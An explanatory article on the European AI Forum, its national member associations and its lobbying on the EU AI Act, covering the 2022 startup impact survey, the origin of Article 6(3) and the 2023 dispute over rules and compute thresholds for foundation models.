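# The European AI Forum and its lobbying on the EU AI Act

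## The European AI Forum, its members and the law it lobbies on

The European AI Forum (EAIF) is an umbrella organisation of national artificial intelligence associations with its seat in Brussels. Its members include Germany's KI Bundesverband and France's Hub France IA, whose own members build, sell or use AI. The Forum began in June 2020 as a series of conferences and took legal form in 2023. It has pressed the EU institutions for AI rules that startups and small firms can meet, including through a 2022 survey of startups and an October 2023 statement on foundation models. Its lobbying focuses mainly on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence.

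AI regulation can weigh more heavily on startups than on large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. The technical file for a medical imaging system is about as long whether its maker employs ten people or ten thousand, but a startup spreads the cost over fewer sales and usually has no legal department. Rules written with large companies in mind can keep small ones out of a market, so politicians who want European alternatives to American and Chinese suppliers have reason to listen when founders complain. Large companies also gain from lighter rules, and a request for them wins more sympathy when made on behalf of startups than on behalf of a company like Microsoft, so the weight of the Forum's arguments depends partly on who backs it.

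### How the AI Act works

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and medical devices, and requires chatbots that people could mistake for humans to disclose that they are AI. Spam filters and most video games face no new rules. These examples come from a slide deck, *AI related EU Policy Initiatives* (2026).

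Duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and more lightly on the deployer, who uses it in their own work. A startup selling software that screens job applications is a provider, and the employer who buys it is a deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it for human oversight, accuracy and security. Before selling the system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment to check that it meets these requirements. Some providers may do the assessment themselves, while others need an outside body. Harmonised standards, a type of European technical standard, make compliance easier because the law presumes that a firm following one meets the matching duty. Without them, a small firm has to work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy means.

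The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which developers can build into many products. Providers must document these models and inform the firms that build on them. Providers of the most capable models, which the law classes as posing systemic risk, have extra duties, including testing and incident reporting. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of computing work.

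The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each adopted a position and then settled the text with the Commission in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). New transparency rules took effect the same day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Most duties for high-risk AI systems were also due to apply that day, but lawmakers postponed them in July 2026.

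### From conference to association

The Forum's documented history starts in June 2020, on the last day of Croatia's presidency of the Council. The French AI news site ActuIA and the Dutch knowledge platform openresearch.amsterdam both give that date and name CroAI from Croatia, Hub France IA and KI Bundesverband as the initiators. But the Dutch coalition NL AIC also counts itself among the initiators, and KI Bundesverband's page *European Policy* calls the German association "the initiator" without mentioning partners. ActuIA and openresearch.amsterdam use nearly identical wording, evidently the Forum's own, so they amount to one account. That account, in which the Dutch joined later, is still the better one because it comes from the network as a whole.

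The founders planned two conferences a year, one towards the end of each Council presidency. The timing suited a lobby, because the presidency rotates among governments every six months and its holder chairs the member states' talks on draft laws. The sixth conference ran online from Brussels on 15 December, in 2022 if the conferences had kept to schedule. ActuIA reported that nine national associations cooperated on it, with panels on the AI Act's progress in Parliament, data sharing and education, the economics of AI, and the EU's digital innovation hubs, which help firms adopt new technology. The tenth took place in Berlin on 6 December 2024, according to Hub France IA's *Federating French AI players*. The autumn 2025 issue of the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2025) announced the twelfth for that December, but by June 2026 the organisers were advertising it for 29 September 2026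 in Brussels.

By then the conference series had become a legal entity. Its company profile on the partnering site b2match, *European AI Forum*, lists 2023 as the founding year and the legal form as AISBL, an international non-profit association under Belgian law. Sources disagree about the Forum's age because the network dates from 2020 and the association from 2023. An AISBL can sign contracts and receive money in its own name, and the Forum is looking for funding. The same profile offers it as a partner for consortia bidding under ten calls of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

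Marloes Pomp, a working group chair at the Dutch coalition, was one of the association's early officers and became vice-president in 2023. Jeannette Gorzala, a corporate and technology lawyer, held the same title by February 2024, when she spoke at the Cannes AI festival (WAICF, *Jeannette GORZALA*). The November 2025 issue of the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2025) names Daniel Abbou as president, Piotr Mieczkowski of the Digital Poland foundation as vice-president and Linas Petkevičius, president of the Lithuanian association, as a board member. All three also hold posts in national associations. Abbou is managing director of KI Bundesverband, the forum's largest German member.

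### The member associations

In an August 2025 press release, the European AI Forum (2025) listed ten full members and three associated members from outside the EU. Slovenia's SLOAI became a full member in June 2026, according to the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026). An earlier Slovenian body, AI4SI, belonged to the network during its conference years but was not on the 2025 list.

| Country | Association | Standing | In the network |
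|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | KI Bundesverband | Full | June 2020, initiator |
| France | Hub France IA | Full | June 2020, initiator |
| Croatia | CroAI | Full | June 2020, initiator |
| Austria | AI Austria | Full | By the sixth conference |
| Bulgaria | AI Cluster Bulgaria | Full | By the sixth conference |
| Netherlands | NL AI Coalitie | Full | By the sixth conference |
| Poland | Digital Poland foundation (AI Poland) | Full | By the sixth conference |
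| Lithuania | Artificial Intelligence Association of Lithuania | Full | By the sixth conference |
| Czech Republic | Česká asociace umělé inteligence | Full | By August 2025 |
| Sweden | AI Sweden | Full | August 2025 |
| Slovenia | SLOAI | Full | June 2026 |
| Albania | AI Albania | Associated | August 2025 |
| Georgia | Georgia Artificial Intelligence Association | Associated | August 2025 |
| Serbia | Serbian AI Association | Associated | August 2025 |

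KI Bundesverband is the member with the best public record, because Germany requires lobbyists to register. It was founded on 16 March 2018, according to KI Bundesverband's *Board of Directors*. It started with 60 members and had almost 400 by its fourth anniversary, according to its news page *German AI Association and Joint European Disruptive Initiative partner*. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 635 members in June 2026, of whom 66 are individuals. In a press release that month, KI Bundesverband (2026) gave the figure as "more than 650". The release also announced a change of statutes and new corporate members, including companies that use AI in their business. In the AI Act's terms, an association of providers is admitting more deployers, whose interests sometimes differ from those of providers. For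 example, a deployer may welcome a rule that requires its supplier to document a product properly.

Entrepreneurs fill the association's unpaid board. Jörg Bienert, a founding member and longtime chairman, had earlier started ParStream, a data company that Cisco bought in 2015. According to KI Bundesverband (2025), Annika von Mutius handles government relations on the board that members elected in November 2025. She co-founded and co-leads Empion, a human resources technology startup. The AI Act lists some uses of AI in employment as high-risk. Another board member, Philipp Müller, runs Signatrix, which supplies computer vision to retailers.

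Some interests inside the association do not favour lighter rules. Its task force on AI regulation has working groups on certification and liability, ethics and bias, and high-risk systems and bans. Robert Kilian, one of the three people on its steering committee, heads CertifAI, a company that tests and certifies AI. Such companies can earn money from conformity assessments. The task force holds that regulation can help companies develop products and give innovation a direction if it is flexible enough and gives them legal clarity.

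Hub France IA, active since 2017, has a broader membership. Its presentation, *Uniting the national AI ecosystem*, lists large corporations first, then small and mid-sized companies, startups, software publishers, local authorities, government services, laboratories, schools, investment funds, law firms and professional associations. A general assembly meets once a year, and the members renew the board of directors every three years. Rim Tehraoui is president. Besides lobbying, the association maps the French market, where it counted 597 AI startups and suppliers in 2025, and works on European projects such as AI Factory France, part of the EU's supercomputing programme. Its AI Act Compass working group brings lawyers and engineers together to help companies find out which of the law's regimes applies to them and what they must do by when. This work gives the association first-hand knowledge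 of where firms get stuck. It also gives its experts an interest in having a workable law rather than no law.

AI Austria joined during the conference years, and an executive board member in Vienna created the Forum's b2match profile. The remaining associations organise local AI communities as much as they lobby. CroAI runs the AI2Future conference in Zagreb. The Lithuanian association holds meetups in several cities and in October 2025 held a conference with Vilnius University on AI in medicine. The Digital Poland foundation runs a competition for student theses on AI. The foundation's Mieczkowski also sits on a council that promotes Bielik, a Polish language model, alongside the head of Google Cloud in Poland.

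AI Sweden is a different kind of body. In August 2025 the European AI Forum introduced it as its newest member, describing it as Sweden's national centre for applied AI, with more than 160 partners and over 80 experts. However, an earlier list on openresearch.amsterdam already included it in the network. It probably took part in the conferences before it formally joined.

On 18 November 2025, during a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, the associations from the two biggest national economies, KI Bundesverband and Hub France IA, signed a cooperation agreement at the French embassy. Von Mutius and Abbou signed for the German association and Tehraoui for the French one. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and the French ambassador, François Delattre, attended. According to the European AI Forum, the two associations will coordinate their advocacy for a sovereign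 European AI strategy, develop cross-border projects, help startups reach markets and high-performance computers, and take common positions on laws including the AI Act. The common positions matter most inside the Forum, because two founding members, one of which supplies the president, can now agree on a position before the other associations meet.

### Whom the Forum speaks for

The Forum, which calls itself the largest European AI organisation, has full members from only eleven of the EU's 27 countries, even counting Slovenia. It has none from Italy or Spain, the EU's third and fourth largest economies.

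Its membership figures are harder to accept. In early 2024 it claimed more than 2,000 "AI entrepreneurs". NL AIC also gave more than 2,000, but counted "members", including large companies, organisations and individual experts. In August 2025 the press release welcoming AI Sweden still gave a total of over 2,000, calling them "innovators" in one paragraph and "entrepreneurs" in another. On 2 October 2025, in a consultation statement on the EU's planned Innovation Act, the European AI Forum (2025) claimed over 3,000 members in 13 associations. It already had 13 associations in August (ten full and three associated members), so the claimed total grew by half in about two months without a new association to account for it.

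A recount could explain the jump, since the national figures depend heavily on who is counted as a member. Hub France IA gives "300+ members" in its presentation and 800 on its website, where one sentence describes the 800 as "members and partners". Adding KI Bundesverband's 635 members, AI Sweden's 160 partners and the lower French figure yields about 1,100. With the higher French figure, the total is about 1,600. The other ten associations would then need between 1,400 and 1,900 members to reach 3,000. That is possible if they count individuals, as several associations of enthusiasts and researchers might. In that case, many of the 3,000 would be people with an interest in AI. The number of startups behind the Forum's positions is certainly smaller than 3,000. By June 2026 the European AI Forum was using more careful wording, "more than 3,000 companies, startups, research institutions,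 and AI experts".

In its b2match profile, the Forum says it has no affiliation with any political party or public institution. This may be true of the Brussels association, but the NL AI Coalitie is a public-private partnership, AI Sweden is partly state-funded, and Hub France IA admits government services as members. Some of the groups asking Brussels for more investment in AI are therefore partly funded by public investment in AI, though this doesn't make them mouthpieces of their governments. In November 2025 the Dutch coalition, now called AI Coalition 4 NL, called for €5 billion of targeted investment in the Netherlands.

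Most of the Forum's demands do favor small firms. In the October statement it asked for equal access to regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which firms test systems under a regulator's supervision, with proportionate requirements "to prevent capture by large incumbents". It wanted public buyers to reserve budget shares for startups and to stop demanding full transfer of intellectual property. It also asked for guarantees that would let young companies borrow against their patents, data and models. A corporation with a strong balance sheet would gain little from these measures and could lose contracts. Six days later, the European AI Forum (2025) responded to the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, a plan to spread AI through business and government, by asking for binding adoption targets and faster public tenders. Faster tenders would help small suppliers most, but higher adoption would benefit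 anyone who sells AI, including the American companies whose dominance the Forum deplores.

The interests of small and large developers coincide more fully on copyright. In June 2026 the Forum asked the Commission to confirm that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining cover the whole process of training an AI model. Startups without licensing lawyers would welcome that, as would every large laboratory. The startup label therefore fits the Forum's positions on training data less well than it fits those on procurement and finance, where it fits well, and membership lists alone are not enough to judge whether it is fair.

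How the members arrive at these positions is unclear. The October issue of the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2025) called the papers the collective voice of Europe's AI community, but neither the Innovation Act statement nor the Apply AI statement describes a member vote or consultation.

### Money and people

The Forum is listed in the EU Transparency Register, the public database of organisations that lobby the EU institutions, under number 144475251095-14. Its working arrangements look modest. Its postal address in 2025 was care of BeCentral, a shared digital campus in Brussels. A board member, Petkevičius, edits the monthly newsletter, and the president has a day job in Berlin.

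KI Bundesverband, the German member, reported the equivalent of one full-time lobbyist in June 2026 and named membership fees as its main source of funds. Eighteen months earlier, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024) listed the equivalent of 0.75 of a full-time lobbyist, and 439 members as of the end of 2023. For 2022, the association declared between €10,001 and €20,000 of lobbying spending and no public grant above €20,000, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023).

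These figures leave out a related non-profit company, the Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz, which shares the association's address, telephone number, website and policy mailbox. In its separate register entry, it declared €70,001 to €80,000 of lobbying costs for 2025 and listed public grants first among its sources of income (Bundestag, 2026). The association's entry alone therefore understates the German group's lobbying spending and omits this public funding.

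Even so, the sums are tiny by Brussels standards. The technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying there and employs 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Meta alone has a budget above €10 million. LobbyControl's *Report Lobby League 2026* covers only the 173 industry lobbyists that declare €1 million or more, and technology is the top sector there too, with €73 million. The comparison is rough because the German register covers lobbying in Berlin, but the gap is too large for any plausible correction to close.

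Access to the Commission is also concentrated. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) found that 500 organisations accounted for 47 per cent of the 27,523 lobby meetings the Commission logged between December 2024 and May 2026, an average of about 26 each. The Forum competes for the remaining meetings with several bodies that also claim to represent technology firms: DigitalEurope, whose members include the largest companies in the sector, Allied for Startups, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which a European Commission events page calls "Europe's largest tech SME network". A small umbrella group has to rely on routes to officials that take fewer resources, such as its conferences, its members' contacts with national ministers and, since 2026, a seat on the AI Act Advisory Forum, the Commission's official panel of stakeholders.

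## 2021 to 2022: the first draft of the AI Act and the startup survey

### What the associations asked for

A month before the Commission published its draft, KI Bundesverband (2021) argued in a nine-point plan that Europe should have no general AI law. It said such a law would be unworkable because nobody could tell whether a program used AI without reading its code. It wanted the EU to update existing rules for sectors such as cars, aviation and healthcare, and to add new ones only for risky uses that those rules missed, such as facial recognition. It also said no rule should demand more of an AI system than of a person doing the same task. The association warned that small firms would suffer most, as they had under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, after which Google and Facebook gained market share in advertising.

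The proposal of 21 April 2021 was the kind of law the association had opposed. It defined AI by a list of techniques: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The associations soon accepted the principle of a risk-based law and turned to the details, on which they did not all agree.

A working group of experts from three large banks, BNP Paribas, La Banque Postale and Société Générale, wrote Hub France IA's reply, *Questions sur la proposition de la Commission européenne pour la réglementation* (2021). The group asked the Commission to limit the definition of AI to machine learning. It feared that the wider definition might bring even a spreadsheet that helps judge a borrower's solvency under the law. It proposed splitting the high-risk class into a very short list of uses subject to the full rules and another list subject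 to principles that firms could apply in their own way. The group also wanted systems used to fight fraud and money laundering removed from the class.

The bankers also raised a practical problem with retraining, which firms do regularly because a model performs worse as new data diverge from the data it learned from. If each retraining counted as a "substantial modification", it would require a new conformity assessment, and firms would probably retrain less often and run worse models. The group also wanted the rules to apply to every supplier, including small ones, a position no startup lobby would have chosen. Banks already have auditors and compliance staff, as the group pointed out, so uniform rules would be a lighter burden for them than for a young competitor.

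In a short, undated paper, AI Austria warned that a company could too easily escape the draft's definition of AI by building a prohibited or high-risk system with techniques missing from the list. It wanted the same rules to apply to any system with the same effect. It also asked for well-funded supervisors and a firm ban on biometric mass surveillance, without exceptions for particular crimes, but did not ask for a shorter high-risk list.

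The Forum set out its joint position on 6 August 2021 in *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act*. Seven national bodies signed it: KI Bundesverband, Hub France IA, AI Austria, CroAI, AI Cluster Bulgaria, the Digital Poland foundation and Slovenia's AI4SI. Several passages, including the one on biometrics, match AI Austria's paper almost word for word. The paragraph on the definition of AI shows that the text was pieced together. It first asks for a narrower definition that covers only "real AI applications", then asks for the rules to cover other techniques with an equivalent effect. The first request would exclude the solvency spreadsheet, but the second could include it again.

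The joint reply's boldest proposal was to let startups create their own regulatory sandboxes, under a code of conduct and with no duty to involve the authorities. A startup would have to comply fully only after finding "product-market fit", which usually takes real customers. A hiring tool could have screened real applicants before any regulator looked at it. On high-risk systems, the signatories asked for clearer categories and industry guidelines. They did not ask to shorten the list of high-risk uses, and they gave no cost figures.

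KI Bundesverband went further in September 2022, when its managing director, Daniel Abbou, addressed the German parliament's digital committee. In *Statement by Daniel Abbou on the AI Act* (2022), he said the high-risk class included applications that posed little risk, and proposed that a system should have to meet several criteria at once to count as critical. He argued that only large companies could afford outside assessors, but gave no figure for the cost. He also backed AI Sweden's suggestion to use the definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These complaints were not specific to startups, since the much larger digital industry association Bitkom had objected to both the Act's definition of AI and its high-risk classification in *The AI Act* (2022) that February.

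The associations got most of what they wanted on the definition of AI. The final Act drops the list of techniques and stays close to the OECD's wording, although it still covers some logic-based systems that the French bankers wanted to exclude. The authorities still supervise sandboxes, and small firms get priority access. The final ban on live facial recognition by police in public places kept exceptions that the Forum had wanted to remove.

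### The AI Act Impact Survey

Until late 2022 the associations had little data behind their warnings about startups. appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, ran a survey to collect some. Six national bodies helped distribute the questionnaire: AI Austria, AI Poland, AI Sweden, Hub France IA, KI Bundesverband and NL AI Coalitie. Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* presented the results on 12 December 2022.

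Between mid-October and mid-November, 113 startups and other AI developers in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden answered the survey. Fifteen venture capital firms filled in a separate questionnaire between early November and early December. The table gives the main results; the investors' plans and the share of firms unsure of their risk class come from ActuIA's report on the survey.

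| Question | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk class of the firm's flagship product | 113 firms | 33% high-risk, about 15% unsure; published as "33% - 50%" |
| Is the system "general purpose"? | 112 firms | 45% yes |
| Expected effect on the firm | 142 answers, several allowed | 51% slower development; about 12% stopping AI work or relocating; about 16% positive |
| Own estimate of compliance costs | 63 estimates | 50% between €160,000 and €330,000; about 20% higher |
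| Effect on the competitiveness of EU AI startups | 14 or 15 investors | 73% expect a decline |
| Where investors would put more money | 19 answers, several allowed | 42% European startups without AI; 36% AI startups outside Europe; 16% AI startups in Europe |

Firms rated data governance and risk management as the hardest requirements, and thought record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation manageable. Most wanted help in the form of practical guidance, case studies or advice, and 76 wanted money. Some doubted the sandboxes, and one respondent pointed out that an AI product needs paying customers, who "exist in the real world and not in sandboxes".

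The report's one detailed case is a healthcare startup that was developing a system to warn intensive care staff of rising pressure in a patient's brain. Certification under the EU's existing rules for medical devices would cost it €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of about 12 months. It had already dropped a model for predicting hospitals' demand for donated blood, because the hospitals' data protection officers could not give it access to the data. The founders could not estimate what the AI Act would add, and were considering switching to AI for music and other creative work. The case illustrates how the combined demands of several laws can burden a small firm, but all its measured costs come from laws older than the AI Act.

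Liebl and Klein drew six recommendations from the results:

1. Keep European competitiveness at the centre of the debate.
2. Narrow the high-risk criteria until the share of affected systems is closer to the 5 to 15 per cent the Commission had expected.
3. Take account of startups that provide general-purpose AI when setting duties for it.
4. Find and remove bottlenecks early, for example in outside conformity assessments.
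5. Design sandboxes that protect firms while they innovate and are attractive enough to use.
6. Revise the Coordinated Plan, the EU's programme for AI investment and policy, around the needs of startups, and cut compliance costs.

### How far the numbers hold

The second recommendation rests on the survey's most quoted comparison, 33 to 50 per cent against 5 to 15 per cent. The 50 per cent figure appears to be the 33 per cent who called their product high-risk plus the 15 per cent who did not know, rounded up, so it assumes that every unsure firm would turn out to be high-risk. The questionnaire for investors gave the high-risk share as about 38 per cent, with another 17 per cent possible. These figures presumably came from an early count.

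The two ranges also measure different things. Each firm classified only its flagship product, using short descriptions and a pointer to the law's annexes, and 35 per cent of the firms had not looked at the AI Act before. The Commission had estimated the high-risk share of all AI applications, which would include every spam filter and stock forecast in use. A third of startups could have a high-risk flagship even if only a tenth of all applications were high-risk, so the survey does not refute the Commission's estimate, contrary to what Liebl and Klein claimed. The share of startups with a high-risk flagship matters more to founders, because a firm whose only product is high-risk bears the full duties however rare such products are in the wider economy.

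The figure on firms leaving Europe is less reliable. Liebl and Klein wrote in their summary that 16 per cent of startups consider giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. In the body of the report, they put that share at around 12 per cent and gave about 16 per cent as the share expecting a positive effect. They may have mixed up the two numbers or used different totals, since 18 answers would be 16 per cent of the 113 firms and just under 13 per cent of the 142 answers, but the report gives no counts. Allied for Startups' *Summary* of the survey points out that a firm that moved would still be subject to the law if it kept selling in the EU.

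The 45 per cent result is almost useless for estimating how many startups now have duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The questionnaire used a definition from the 2022 negotiations, under which a "general purpose" system was one that performed generally applicable functions such as image recognition, pattern detection or translation. A small computer vision company could easily meet that definition. The final Act instead regulates general-purpose *models*, which must be capable of a wide range of tasks.

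The figure of 73 per cent for investors matches 11 out of 15, although the chart gives a base of 14. Only 60 per cent of the investors had looked at the AI Act before, and only superficially. The questionnaire told them the law's expected costs and benefits and the provisional high-risk share before asking about competitiveness. The answers of 11 investors briefed in this way are weak evidence for a forecast about European venture capital.

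Liebl and Klein acknowledged two limitations. Their sample covered only part of the startup community, for which they cited rough totals of 500 AI startups in France, Germany and Sweden in 2020 and 1,600 across Europe, including the UK, in 2019. They also did not control for how well respondents knew the law, though they had supplied guidance. Neither limitation addresses self-selection. Firms heard of the survey through associations that were campaigning on the law, and founders worried about the AI Act had more reason to spend time on the questionnaire.

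### Where the cost range came from

The survey's range of €160,000 to €330,000 came from the Commission's figures. The questionnaire quoted two estimates from the Commission's impact assessment work, both for a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product. If the company had no quality management system (the documented procedures by which a firm controls how it designs, tests and corrects its products), setting one up and assessing the product would cost €193,000 to €330,050. If it already had a system, the cost would be €159,000 to €202,000. The survey's range runs from the bottom of the lower estimate to the top of the higher one, rounded.

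Respondents read the Commission's figures immediately before giving their own. People asked for an uncertain number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, so unsurprisingly, half of the 63 estimates fell inside the Commission's range. The result cannot confirm the Commission's figures, but it also gives no reason to think they are too low. Fifty of the 113 firms gave no usable estimate. One French startup replied that it had four people and nobody responsible for quality, whereas the Commission's example was a company of 50.

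The proposal's explanatory memorandum gave a much lower figure for compliance, €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Hub France IA's bankers objected in 2021 that this left out most of the work of implementing the requirements, which they estimated at €60,000 to €100,000 without showing a calculation. Much of the gap between €6,000 and €330,000 comes from the quality management system, which a company sets up once and can reuse for later products, so its cost per system is far lower for a bank with dozens of AI systems than for a startup with one.

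In December 2020, four months before the Commission published its proposal, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, gave the first version of the assessment a negative opinion. One reason was that it was unclear whether fixed costs could shut small firms out of the market, which was also the startups' central argument. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), officials then rewrote the cost section, separated one-off from running costs and explained how sandboxes would help small firms.

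### A later count of 628 startups

After the Act had become law, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a sister organisation of appliedAI, returned to the high-risk question. Its *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026 with funding from Bavaria's digital ministry, drew on descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German startups. A language model sorted the uses into the Act's risk classes, and legal experts reviewed the results. The study could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, it classified 142, or 25.4 per cent, as high-risk.

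This is better evidence than the survey because it does not depend on who chose to answer or on how founders read the law. It also makes the survey's upper figure look implausible, at least for Germany. Even if all 69 unclassified startups were high-risk, the share would be 34 per cent, roughly the bottom of the survey's range.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 per cent high-risk applications does not apply to German AI startups. But like the survey, it compared a share of firms with a share of applications. It classified each startup by its riskiest use, and the startups averaged almost four uses each. If every high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, about 6 per cent of uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the published totals. The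 researchers also left out the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would lower the high-risk count.

In 2022, the investors had expected high-risk startups to become less attractive and lose value. By the time of the study, investors had not turned away from the German high-risk startups, which had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for the low-risk ones. However, a few very large funding rounds distort both averages, and the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, so investors may still turn away.

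### Who used the survey, and the origin of Article 6(3)

According to ActuIA, the survey's sponsors shared the data with members of the European Parliament. KI Bundesverband published the summary, including the 16 per cent figure, which Allied for Startups repeated. ActuIA used the 12 per cent figure from the body of the report. In France, the survey prompted a longer paper, which Hub France IA released on 20 February 2023 with thirty co-signatories, as it explained in *Un Position Paper sur l’AI Act pour porter d’une seule voix l’avis* (2023). In the paper, Hub France IA (2023) cited the survey as a warning about lost competitiveness and investment.

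Article 6(3) is the change in the law that comes closest to the survey's second recommendation. It concerns Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

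The survey cannot have been the origin of this idea, because the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days before Liebl and Klein published. The Council's text already exempted listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's position of June 2023 also tied the high-risk label to a significant risk of harm. Its members could have had the survey in mind, but they had heard the same complaint from many others. Bulgaria had commented on the classification criteria in a Council of the EU (2021) paper, and Bitkom had followed in February 2022. In April 2023 a committee of the French Senate (2023) asked for a more precise Annex III to prevent firms from over-complying, though it also wanted to add uses to the list.

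In September 2022, before the Council's vote, Abbou asked that a system should have to meet several criteria before it counts as critical. His request is closer in spirit to the exemption in Article 6(3) than anything in the survey. KI Bundesverband is therefore one of several plausible influences on the exemption, but nothing shows that it was the decisive one. By July 2023, both the Council and Parliament had written a version of the exemption into their texts. That month, KI Bundesverband, which calls itself the German AI Association in English, made high-risk systems one of the five issues in its position paper for the trilogue (German AI Association, 2023).

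## 2023: the dispute over rules for foundation models

### Three positions in the trilogue

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, which does not work for a model that customers can use for almost anything. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, how to regulate the models behind such products became one of the hardest questions in the negotiation. In 2023, politicians and lobbyists mostly used the term "foundation models" for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models.

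Parliament wanted duties for the developers of all foundation models. Article 28b of its June 2023 position would have required them to test their models for performance, safety and cybersecurity and to give usable instructions to the firms building on those models, according to Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training, as the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory explained in *Byte by byte* (2023).

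Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed three tiers of rules in October. All foundation models would face transparency duties. "Very capable" models, identified by the computing power used to train them, would face extra duties, including outside testing. A third tier covered general-purpose systems with many business or private users. Parliament gave up its uniform rules, and after the trilogue of 24 October a deal on tiers looked close, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. In a Council working group on 9 November, however, Germany, France and Italy led objections to any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

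On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued that the risks lay in the uses of AI and not in the technology, according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing how a model works and what it can and cannot do. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that penalties could follow only after repeated breaches.

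The Commission offered a compromise the next day. It kept two tiers, with computing power as the initial test for the upper one, and added codes of practice to help developers comply.

### The Forum's alternative: open and closed models

On the day of the October trilogue, the European AI Forum published *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) jointly with three German companies, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. The signatories did not oppose tiers in principle. They rejected computing power as the way to identify "very capable" models, and complained that the Spanish duties were vague, did not address trade secrets and would slow companies down. They proposed to sort models by openness instead:

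- **All models.** Developers would document the model, its training data, its known risks, its test results and its environmental impact, along with the code and settings needed to replicate the training. They would also do internal red-teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it, and cooperate with the AI Office.
- **Open models.** Developers who published the model, the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties.
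- **Closed models.** Developers would need outside red-teaming by approved testers and a system for managing risks before release, then regular checks by independent auditors. They would also have to inform the firms building on their models.

This scheme would have been hard on some of the companies the Forum represents. A five-person startup selling access to a closed model would have needed outside testers and auditors, while a company the size of Meta could have released a far more powerful open model without either. The duty to publish also made allowance for trade secrets, so a developer might have published the model and little else. Publishing a model helps outside researchers find faults, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

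### The case against FLOPs

The Forum and its co-signatories wrongly wrote that training FLOPs are "generally related to CPU usage, not GPU usage". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, whichever chip performs it. Nearly all the FLOPs in a large model's training run are performed on GPUs or similar specialised chips, which carry out many operations in parallel. The signatories also spelled out FLOPS as operations per second, which measures a chip's speed, whereas a training threshold is set in total operations.

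They also went too far in denying any correlation between compute and capability. Among models of similar design and date, those trained with more compute usually perform better, which is why companies pay for it. Their point about risk is stronger, because the same model, with the same training compute, can summarise meeting notes or write phishing emails.

A rule of thumb for estimating training compute shows whom the threshold affects. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the operations the computer performs per parameter for each token, which are about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical models.

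| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.84% |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 63% |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 360% |

The first has as many parameters as the model that the French startup Mistral AI released in autumn 2023, and would need about 120 times as much training compute to reach the threshold. It also falls just short of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's later guide figure for whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only system above 10^25 FLOP. In practice, the threshold the Forum opposed exempted European startups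 from the heaviest duties.

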